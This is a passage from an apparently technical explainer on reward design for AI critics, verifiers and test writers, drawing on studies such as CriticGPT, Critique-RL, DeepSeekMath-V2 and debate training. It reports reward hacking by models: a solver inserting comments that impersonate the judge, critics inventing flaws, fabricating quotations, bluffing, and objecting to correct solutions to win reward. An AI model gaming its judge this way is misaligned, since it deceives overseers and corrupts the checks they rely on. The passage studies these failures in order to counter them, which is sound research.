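The share of usable tests barely changed. Inputs that expose bugs are often unusual cases whose correct output is harder to work out, so a model that looks for such inputs makes more mistakes about the outputs. A principal with a slow but reliable program to compute the outputs should prefer the separate reward, because the auditor then only has to find the input.

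Without such a program, a failed test is weaker evidence than it seems. The model trained on fixed bugs gave a wrong expected output in 28.4% of its tests. If the faulty programs fail nearly all of those tests, then 28.4 / (28.4 + 34.0), or about 45%, of the failures are caused by mistakes in the tests. If the model made as many mistakes when testing correct programs, it would raise a false alarm on about 28% of them. But someone reading the report only has to check whether one expected output is right, which is usually much easier than reviewing the program.

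All the programs in this experiment were faulty, so the model never had to decide whether to write a test. An auditor does, and the incentive is the same as for locating errors. Suppose a test that meets both conditions earns 1, a correct pass earns 1, and everything else earns 0. If the auditor can write a successful test for 37% of faulty programs, flagging a program has the higher expected reward only when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Agarwal and colleagues, whose auditor backs each flag with a single assertion, give a reward of only 0.05 for correctly declining to flag, which makes attempting a test more worthwhile.

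Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained a test writer alongside a solver. The model writes five tests for a program, and the trainer runs a reference solution to check their expected outputs. Before the solver has any recorded failures on a problem, the reward is

reward = 0.5 × share of valid tests + 0.5 × share of tests that the program fails

The trainer replaces wrong expected outputs with the reference solution's outputs before testing the program, so the model cannot earn reward by making a correct program fail. However, five easy, valid tests earn 0.5 even if they expose no errors. On Wang and colleagues' measure of test generation, their trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 15.29, slightly more than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's 14.72.

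These methods all need some source of truth during training. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes UTRL, a similar method, as rewarding tests both for being valid and for telling programs apart. According to *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), UTRL relies on reference programs during training, while CURE uses trusted tests instead. After training, the test writer can work without either. When Li and colleagues used ten generated tests per problem to choose among a solver's programs, the chosen programs were correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% with UTGen's tests and 38.3% with tests by human experts.

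### Three rewards for repair

A critic can also earn a reward by helping the solver. The solver writes an answer, the critic comments on it, the solver revises the answer, and the judge checks the revision. This method needs only a way to check answers, not labels for steps or explanations.

Xi and colleagues tried three such rewards on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, with a 3-billion-parameter critic and a solver of the same size that did not learn during the critic's training. Let *r*₀ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r*₁ be the same for the revision. The rewards are:

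- revision reward = *r*₁
- improvement reward = *r*₁ − *r*₀
- correction reward = 1 if *r*₀ = 0 and *r*₁ = 1; 0.2 if *r*₀ = 1 and *r*₁ = 1; and 0 if *r*₁ = 0

| First answer → revision | Revision reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The revision and improvement rewards both produced the overly conservative critic described in the first section. This is unsurprising, because the two rewards differ only by *r*₀, which the critique cannot change.

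The correction reward produced the overly aggressive critic. Under each of the three rewards, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

A simple model shows how the rewards can produce both failures. Suppose the solver keeps any answer the critic approves. If the critic objects, the solver corrects a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoils a right one 40% of the time. Under the revision reward, objecting gains 0.2 on a wrong answer and loses 0.4 on a right one, so it raises the expected reward only if the answer is more than 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%, likely to be wrong. Under the correction reward, objecting to a right answer loses only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the threshold drops to 0.08 / 0.28, or 29%. The 3-billion-parameter solver got about 34% of GSM8K problems wrong. A critic that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would therefore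 do best by always approving under the revision reward and always objecting under the correction reward.

### Accuracy first, then repair

Xi and colleagues concluded that the critic should learn to judge answers before it learns to help correct them. Their method, Critique-RL, has two stages of 500 training steps each. Let *v* be 1 if the critic's verdict on the first answer is right and 0 otherwise. Then:

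stage 1 reward = *v*

stage 2 reward = *r*₁ + β₁*v*

In each stage, the trainer also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the stage's starting model. This penalty and the β₁*v* term help the critic keep the accuracy it learned in stage 1. β₁ is 0.2 in the paper's description of the experiments and 0.9 in its sensitivity analysis. In the simple model, these values lower the threshold for objecting from 67% to 60% and 54%, respectively. The critic also gets some reward for spotting an error that the solver then fails to correct.

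For comparison, Xi and colleagues trained other critics on repair alone, using the CTRL method from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the results with a 7-billion-parameter solver and critic. The last two test sets contain kinds of problems that were not in the training data.

| Test set | Accuracy, no critic | Accuracy, CTRL | Accuracy, Critique-RL | Right verdicts, CTRL | Right verdicts, Critique-RL |
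|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 78.1% |
| SVAMP | 80.3% | 85.1% | 89.7% | – | – |
| TheoremQA | 19.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% | – | – |

Xi and colleagues report average gains of 9.02 percentage points on the familiar sets and 5.70 points on the unfamiliar ones over a solver that answers once without a critic. The average gains over CTRL, 3.9 and 2.45 points, better reflect the value of the two stages.

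Extra computation does not explain the whole gain. Xi and colleagues also trained the solver directly by reinforcement learning, without a critic. With a majority vote over 12 answers to each MATH problem, that trained solver reached 56.8% accuracy, below the 58.4% that the original solver reached with one critique and one revision.

Tests with parts of the method removed support the two-stage design, though the effects are modest. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the full method reached 48.6% accuracy on MATH. Accuracy fell to 47.6% without stage 1, 45.9% without stage 2, and 47.3% when stage 2 had neither the verdict reward nor the penalty for moving away from the stage 1 model. Replacing the revision reward in stage 2 with the improvement reward lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. Because the two rewards are nearly equivalent, differences of this size may be due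 to chance, and the difference on AQuA is about as large as the drops there from removing a stage.

### Repair rewards for code and harder mathematics

Xie and colleagues developed CTRL for programming problems. The critic, based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, reads a program without seeing any test results and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The solver then revises the program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

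Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but the model that predicted the reward was unstable. A critique's value depends on how its parts work together, so this model could not easily learn which parts had led to a successful revision. They then switched to GRPO, sampling eight critiques of each program. GRPO does not identify which parts helped either, but it does not rely on predicted rewards.

On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the solver's success rate rose from 7.9% without a critic to 11.8% after one critique from the trained critic and 16.2% after five rounds. Before reinforcement learning, the same critic had raised it to only 8.4%, because its critiques led the solver to break almost as many correct programs as it fixed. However, on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o solved more problems with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one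 (33.4%).

In CTRL, reinforcement learning on repair hardly changed the accuracy of the critic's verdicts. Supervised fine-tuning on critiques written with access to the test results raised the verdicts' F1 score on CodeContests from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1. CTRL therefore also taught verdicts first and repair afterwards, although its reward had no separate term for verdicts.

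Tang and colleagues rewarded both at once:

reward = *v* + λ × (share of revisions that are right)

The second term applies only when the critic correctly flags a wrong solution. The solver writes eight revisions for each critique, so the reward depends less on the luck of a single attempt. But with eight critiques per solution, the solver may have to write 64 revisions for each wrong solution. To save computation, Tang and colleagues set λ to 0 for the first 600 steps and to 1 for the next 300.

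They also trained a critic for all 900 steps with λ at 0, so the last two rows of the table differ only in the repair reward. The solver and the critic were both based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the solver revised an answer only if the critic flagged it.

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward, 600 steps | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
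| Verdict reward, 900 steps | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, 600 steps, then both rewards, 300 steps | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The repair reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, but the verdict reward accounted for most of the improvement, partly because a critic with better verdicts sends fewer right answers back for revision. With the stronger DeepSeek-based solver and critic, adding the repair reward raised accuracy from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered it on the other two sets.

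### Whether a successful repair shows a good critique

A strong solver may correct an error that the critique missed, and a weak solver may fail even after an excellent critique. Results from Xi and colleagues suggest that strong solvers correct errors on their own. They paired a distilled DeepSeek-R1 solver with a critic trained only by supervised fine-tuning. On TheoremQA, the critic's verdicts were right just 24% of the time, barely more than the 22% it would have scored by calling every answer correct. Yet the solver's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8% after revision. With the Critique-RL critic, whose verdicts were right 51% of the time, the solver's accuracy rose only slightly higher, to 30.4%.

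Weaker evidence suggests that some solvers cannot use good advice. In a test with untrained models, Xie and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter critic the results of running each program. Its critiques raised the success rate of a solver of the same size by half, but raised a 14-billion-parameter solver's by only 9% and lowered a 7-billion-parameter solver's by 11%. The last two changes may each reflect a difference of only one problem.

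If the solver's luck were the only difficulty, training would still favour good critiques on average. Suppose a strong solver corrects its answer 80% of the time after a good critique and 60% of the time after a useless one. With one revision each, the good critique gets a higher reward than the useless one 32% of the time, a lower reward 12% of the time, and the same reward otherwise. If a weak solver corrects its answer 10% and 2% of the time, the two critiques get the same reward 88% of the time. The critic needs many more examples to learn from either solver than from one that needs good advice and can use it. Averaging the reward over several revisions per critique reduces the effect of luck.

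A more serious problem is that a critique can be helpful without identifying the error. The critic could solve the problem itself and give the solver the answer, or advise it to start again with a different method. Xie and colleagues instructed their critic not to provide solutions, and Tang and colleagues removed from their fine-tuning data any critiques that risked giving away the answer. However, the repair reward still favours such critiques if they work. The solver changed its programs more when revising them with CTRL's critiques than with its own, which suggests that the trained critic more often recommended major rewrites.

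Xi and colleagues examined 600 critiques that were followed by a successful correction. GPT-4o, given the reference solutions, judged that 96.2% had the right verdict and 93.3% were of high quality. This suggests that few of these corrections followed a bad critique, but it does not show how often the solver would have made them without any critique. The sample also excludes good critiques that the solver failed to use.

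A trainer can separate the critic's contribution from the solver's by giving the same solver different messages about the same wrong solutions. The percentages below are invented to show how to interpret the results.

| Message to the solver | Wrong solutions corrected |
|---|---|
| A request to try again | 30% |
| A statement that the solution is wrong | 38% |
| A critique of a different solution | 39% |
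| The auditor's critique | 50% |
| An expert's description of the actual error | 65% |

In this example, the solver corrects 30% of its errors by trying again, another 8% when told that the solution is wrong, and another 12% when given the auditor's explanation. A critique of a different solution adds almost nothing to the verdict, so the benefit comes from what the auditor wrote about this solution. Even with the expert's description, the solver leaves 35% of its errors uncorrected. That is roughly the limit of what it can do with good advice, so those remaining errors are a poor reason to penalize the auditor. To check whether the auditor is giving away answers, the trainer can remove any final answers and corrected code from its critiques and repeat the test.

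Asking the solver to try again is useful for measurement, but subtracting the success rate of these retries from the reward would not change training under GRPO. The trainer can instead use the retries to remove solutions that the solver nearly always corrects without help, and use the expert's description to remove solutions that the solver cannot correct even with good advice.

Planted errors allow a more direct check because the trainer knows what is wrong with the solution. The trainer can record separately whether the critique identified the error and whether the solver corrected it, then reward a repair only if the critique identified the planted error. A lucky revision or a complete rewrite gets no reward on its own.

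## Learned rewards, where a model assesses the auditor's work

Many of an auditor's explanations can't be checked mechanically. For example, an auditor might object that a proof assumes a function is continuous without showing it, or that a program's error messages could reveal a password. A test suite can't determine whether such an objection is correct, whether it matters, or whether the reader could act on it. People can, but a training run produces far more explanations than they can read. The trainer can instead have a model score each explanation and use the score as all or part of the auditor's reward.

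The scoring model makes mistakes, and training increases the share of outputs that it overrates. Suppose an untrained auditor describes a real flaw in 30% of its explanations, writes nothing useful in 68%, and confidently describes a nonexistent flaw in 2%. The scoring model gives these three kinds of explanation average scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. It would look reliable in a test on the untrained auditor's output because invented flaws are so rare there. But invented flaws score highest, so reinforcement learning makes them more common. Learning to exploit systematic errors in a reward is called reward hacking.

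### CriticGPT and human comparisons of critiques

OpenAI based CriticGPT, its 2024 critic of ChatGPT's code, on GPT-4. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes the training:

1. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program and described it as if they had found it in code review. The contractor had access to a model critic and was asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
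2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it found the inserted bug, whether it contained an invented problem, and how good it was overall.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
4. The critic learned by PPO to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

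Trainers usually fit such a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts which critique people will prefer:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If one critique scores 2 points higher than another, its predicted chance of being preferred is 88%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change that chance, so a high score means that a critique is better than the alternatives, not that it is correct. One of four critiques of a program can rank first even if all four report problems that don't exist.

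The inserted bugs made the comparisons more reliable. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique had found a described bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often on which critique was better when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained only on unaltered programs were much worse at finding both inserted and naturally occurring bugs, probably because the noisier comparisons produced a worse reward model.

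CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match its catch rate. OpenAI also trained a separate classifier to recognise altered programs. Critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where this classifier was most confidently wrong.

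Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. Without the search described below, CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Reporting them would have added little to its reward, which came mostly from programs with other kinds of error.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference may come from the critic persuading the reviewers. OpenAI's *Finding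 GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about invented problems.

### Thoroughness and invented problems

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT conservative. Its claims were much more precise than ChatGPT's, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive.

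OpenAI adjusted this balance after training by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and highlights two passages, while another scores 1.4 and highlights five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per highlighted passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the search picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so it picks the long one, as it does for any bonus above 0.2. OpenAI tried four values and by default used one that gave about four highlighted passages per critique. The principal can change the balance by adjusting the bonus, without retraining the auditor, just as with a flagging threshold applied to stated confidence.

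OpenAI did not know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding invented problems would most help people produce better training data for ChatGPT. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting. Human editing improved the balance. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and the resulting critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own while catching a similar number of bugs.

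### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues needed a verifier for mathematical proofs, which have no test suite. For the first version, experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. The verifier wrote an analysis listing any problems and gave its own score. It was rewarded for following the required format and for giving a score close to the experts'.

This reward did not depend on whether the verifier's analysis was true, so the verifier could earn full marks for a flawed proof by giving it the right score and citing flaws that did not exist.

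To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses, again as 1, 0.5 or 0, and trained a second model to predict these grades. They call this model the meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its own reward depended on how close its grade was to the expert's, so it had the same incentive to hedge as any model paid for partial scores. The verifier's reward then became

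reward = format × score × meta-verification

where format is 1 or 0, score is 1 minus the distance from the expert's score for the proof, and meta-verification is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis.

The table applies this to a proof with a fatal flaw, whose true score is 0. The meta-verifier's grades are examples.

| Verifier's analysis | Score given to the proof | Old reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
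|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the fatal flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies the flaw but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reports no flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the score by the grade prevents the verifier from offsetting a false analysis with a correct score. If the trainer averaged them instead, the analysis with the invented flaw would still receive 0.5. The grade also lets the verifier learn from groups in which every analysis gives the right score, which it could not do under the old reward.

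However, with the product, a verifier that rejects a flawed proof earns nothing if it can't give a valid reason. This raises the threshold for flagging, just as giving no credit for naming the wrong step does.

After the change, the average quality grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. A reward based only on those scores would therefore not have reflected the improvement. But the meta-verifier assigned the quality grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it.

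The meta-verifier's average grade can rise because the verifier writes more valid analyses or because more of its invalid ones are accepted. Suppose the meta-verifier gives only 1 or 0, and initially accepts 98% of valid analyses and 40% of invalid ones. An average grade of 0.85 then means that 78% of the analyses are valid. If the acceptance rates stay the same, a grade of 0.96 means that 97% are valid. But the grade would also rise to 0.96 if the share of valid analyses stayed at 78% and the verifier learned to write invalid ones that the meta-verifier accepts 89% of the time. Experts could tell these cases apart by grading 50 new analyses, of which, on average, about two would be invalid in the first case and about 11 in the second.

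Shao and colleagues do provide some evidence from outside the loop. They used the trained system to write, check and revise proofs of competition problems, and experts assessed the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and its proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition earned 118 of 120 points. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. A verifier that mostly invented flaws would have guided this search poorly. But these results cover few problems and don't show how often the verifier's individual analyses are valid.

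### Labelling proofs without experts

As the solver improved, its errors became harder to find and experts took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to speed up their work, and then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the system generates *m* assessments of whether the problem is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
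3. If at least *k* valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a problem that survives review, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose *n* is 32, and each analysis of a certain flawed proof has an 18% chance of reporting the flaw and surviving review. For a sound proof, each analysis has a 1% chance of reporting an invented flaw that survives review. If one valid analysis is enough (*k* = 1), the system labels the flawed proof correctly almost every time, but it also labels the sound proof "flawed" 28% of the time. If it requires two, it still catches the flawed proof about 99% of the time and mislabels the sound proof only 4% of the time. Another 23% of the time, exactly one analysis of the sound proof reports a flaw that survives review,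 so the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

This calculation assumes that the analyses err independently, but they all come from the same model. If that model doesn't recognise a certain kind of gap, all 32 analyses may miss it. If they do, the system gives the flawed proof a label of 1, and the next verifier earns a reward for passing similar proofs.

Automatic labels completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but give no rate of agreement.

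*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later verifier trained with a similar reward. A meta-verifier grades each of the verifier's analyses by how well it agrees with experts' assessment of the proof. After training with GRPO, the verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. This pipeline scored an F1 of 82.1 on a held-out set, substantially better than GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting.

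Requiring every check to accept a proof catches more errors but also rejects more sound proofs. If the checks are independent and each has a 50% chance of noticing an error, eight checks catch it 99.6% of the time. But if each check also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound proofs, the pipeline rejects 34% of sound proofs.

### Debate against a critic

CriticGPT and DeepSeekMath-V2 both used expert judgments to train the model that gave the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a method that doesn't use such judgments. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged. The solver initially solved slightly fewer problems than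 the judge could, but soon overtook it.

In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic first read the solution and wrote an objection for the judge to consider. The rewards were

solver's reward = *r*

critic's reward = 1 − *r*

If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The same model played both roles with different prompts, and each role got about half of each training batch. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results and, for comparison, to reward a separately trained solver.

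| Solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge after reading the critic | 4 | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Stays near the peak |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The two methods' peak accuracies differ by only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues give more weight to how the methods behave after the peak. Someone who trains without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop there.

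Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). In terms of the four outcomes, with the judge's rejections counted as flags, it is

MCC = (correct passes × catches − misses × false alarms) / √(passed × flagged × right × wrong)

The last four terms are the numbers of solutions the judge passed, solutions it flagged, solutions that were right and solutions that were wrong. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In the following example, the solver gets 740 of 1,000 problems right both times.

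| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward hacking | 700 of 740 | 60 of 260 | 0.76 | 90% | 0.73 |
| After reward hacking | 720 of 740 | 200 of 260 | 0.92 | 78% | 0.33 |

The solver's reward has risen by 0.16 even though it solves no more problems than before. The judge's accuracy is 78%, only slightly better than the 74% it would score by accepting everything. The MCC shows the judge's poor performance more clearly than accuracy does.

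In the real baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the solver's reward rose. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver did not develop the same tricks.

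Slower learning may explain some of this stability. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes would also slow reward hacking. They don't obviously explain the higher peak. However, the calculation overstates the statistical confidence in that difference because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

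More varied training problems may delay hacking but are unlikely to prevent it. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the baseline's training reward rose faster and its held-out accuracy was worse. The gap between training and held-out reward widened less when the reward came from the judge than when it came from true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

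### Why the critic objects to right solutions

The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a solution, even if the solution is correct. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 90% of the time if the critic confirms it, and 75% of the time if the critic raises a weak objection. The critic's expected reward is then 0.10 for confirming and 0.25 for objecting. Objecting gives the higher reward even if the critic is certain that the solution is correct, so its flagging threshold is effectively 0%.

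The critic's behaviour followed this incentive. Its default prompt instructed it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. A prompt to present the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. Some of the critic's objections were about steps that the solver had skipped, and others were about ambiguous wording in the problem.

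An unreliable critic can still improve the solver's reward if its objections work better against wrong solutions than against right ones. The figures below are invented.

| Judge's information | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Solution and a critic that persuades mainly when there is an error | 75% | 20% | 0.55 |
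| Solution and a critic that nearly always persuades | 15% | 10% | 0.05 |

In the second row, the judge rejects more correct solutions than before, but the solver has a stronger incentive to be correct. In the third row, the critic wins almost every time, and the solver's reward barely depends on whether its answer is correct.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they use only the solver's first answer at deployment. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as it makes the solver more accurate. A principal who wants to deploy the critic as an auditor needs usable verdicts, which a critic that objects to everything doesn't provide.

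### How the critic exploited the judge

In early experiments, the critic learned to write much longer objections because the judge favoured them, and it won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues responded by limiting objections to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated.

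The limits also restrict honest criticism, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless the trainer restricts it.

A weaker judge made the problem worse. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mainly on bluffing, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply to the objection made the weaker judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy seen with the normal judge. It brought no benefit with the normal judge. The solver's replies were also poorly argued, with bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

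In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions before a weaker judge. The critic learned to win with harsh but spurious criticisms, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still rose, which is possible as long as correct solutions win slightly more often than wrong ones.

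Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the set-up. Wells and colleagues limited their model's private reasoning to 768 tokens to make the task harder, but they used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve and judge before training. The critic therefore had less to learn about finding real errors. However, Kenton and colleagues had the same trouble before they limited the length of objections, so the choice of problems is probably not the whole explanation. In both experiments, the critic also had an advantage because it could adapt its argument to the finished solution.

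Competition between models can improve a judge's accuracy when each model defends a different answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training two models to win such debates about reading-comprehension questions raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. A debater cannot win just by attacking everything, because the judge must choose one of the two answers.

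### Training the critic on true labels

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a reward based on the truth could improve the critic. They kept the solver fixed and trained two critics separately. They rewarded one for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and the other for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, which meant supporting right solutions and opposing wrong ones.

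The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including held-out ones, so the model could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It could also learn to convince the judge of the truth, but only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or may not change its verdict readily enough.

Suppose the critic's reward is the fraction of eight independent judge votes that favor the right verdict. If each vote is right 60% of the time after a useless explanation and 65% after a good one, the good explanation raises the average reward by only 0.05. The reward's standard deviation is about 0.17, more than three times that difference, so the critic learns slowly and needs many examples to tell which explanations are better.

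A trainer with true labels can get a good classifier faster by rewarding the verdict directly than by rewarding the critic for convincing a judge. Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge also trains its explanation, but a good explanation may earn little reward if the judge ignores it. A judge that responds to confident language will also reward confidence, even when the critic is arguing for the truth.

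### Who checks the judge

Someone has to check the judge's verdicts against a more reliable source, and repeat the check as training changes the auditor's output. OpenAI had more experienced reviewers check a sample of the contractors' ratings, covering about 14% of tasks for the typical contractor. Shao and colleagues checked their automatic labels against experts' judgments.

An easier test is to mix problems with known answers into the auditor's training or testing and compare the judge's verdicts with those answers, as Kenton and colleagues did throughout. However, a judge that remains reliable on competition problems may be easier to fool on tasks where correctness is a matter of interpretation. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using the verdicts of a stronger model that plays no part in training in place of known answers. That would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker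 judge, but not mistakes that both models share.

Customer use also provides evidence. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. They monitor such figures for signs that the coding model is learning to evade review. But developers may follow bad advice or ignore a real bug, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

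A trainer can also test in advance whether a critic is likely to help a particular judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to help, based on experiments without any training. The critic has to be better than the judge at classifying solutions as right or wrong, and the judge has to verify the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's ability alone did not predict whether debate helped. The researchers recommend checking both conditions before using debate to label a new kind of data, in their summary *When does debate help a weak judge?* Most of the benefit in their experiments came from the critic's first message, and further replies made almost no difference.

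A judge that passes this test before training may still stop checking claims carefully once the critic has learned how to impress it. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the same judge with the same instructions gradually wrote shorter and less careful assessments because the solutions it was reading had changed.

### When a critique is easier to check than a solution

Learned rewards depend on the judge being able to assess critiques it could not have written. Shao and colleagues argue that this is realistic for proofs, because checking a reported problem is easier than finding one and models need fewer examples to learn to do it. An auditor may have to check every line of a proof to find that line 12 divides by a number that could be zero, but once it reports this, the judge only has to examine line 12 and what the proof has established about that number.

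This advantage largely disappears when the auditor reports no problems, because the judge then has nothing specific to check and has to search the whole solution itself. A model that grades explanations can therefore detect invented flaws more easily than missed ones. DeepSeekMath-V2 addressed missed flaws with experts' proof scores during initial training, and with repeated analyses once labelling became automatic.

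Errors spread over many parts of a solution are also hard to check from a short critique. Claims that depend on knowledge the judge lacks, such as how an unfamiliar software library behaves, are hard to check too. OpenAI's contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge to review a program, and they would find it difficult to dismiss an obscure but false objection.

It also matters what the judge is asked to decide. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge whether the final answer was right. A real flaw in the reasoning did not settle this, because flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary. If the judge were instead asked whether every step was justified, one confirmed gap would be enough to reject the solution.

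Finally, a judge that can easily verify a real bug is of little use unless the auditor has enough computation to find it. OpenAI's researchers suspected that too little computation explained why their critic did not significantly help people with competition programs. They had sampled many programs to get correct solutions to these hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

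## Training the auditor while the solver also learns

A fixed solver makes errors at a steady rate, but a solver that is also learning makes fewer as it improves, and its error rate may depend on how often the auditor flags its errors. A reward that makes flagging worthwhile at the start of training can therefore fail to make it worthwhile later.

In the example of 1,000 solutions, an auditor with a flagging threshold of 50% stops flagging solutions when the solver's error rate falls from 20% to 5%. If the solver loses reward only for flagged errors, nothing then discourages errors, and they can become common again.

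### The inspection game
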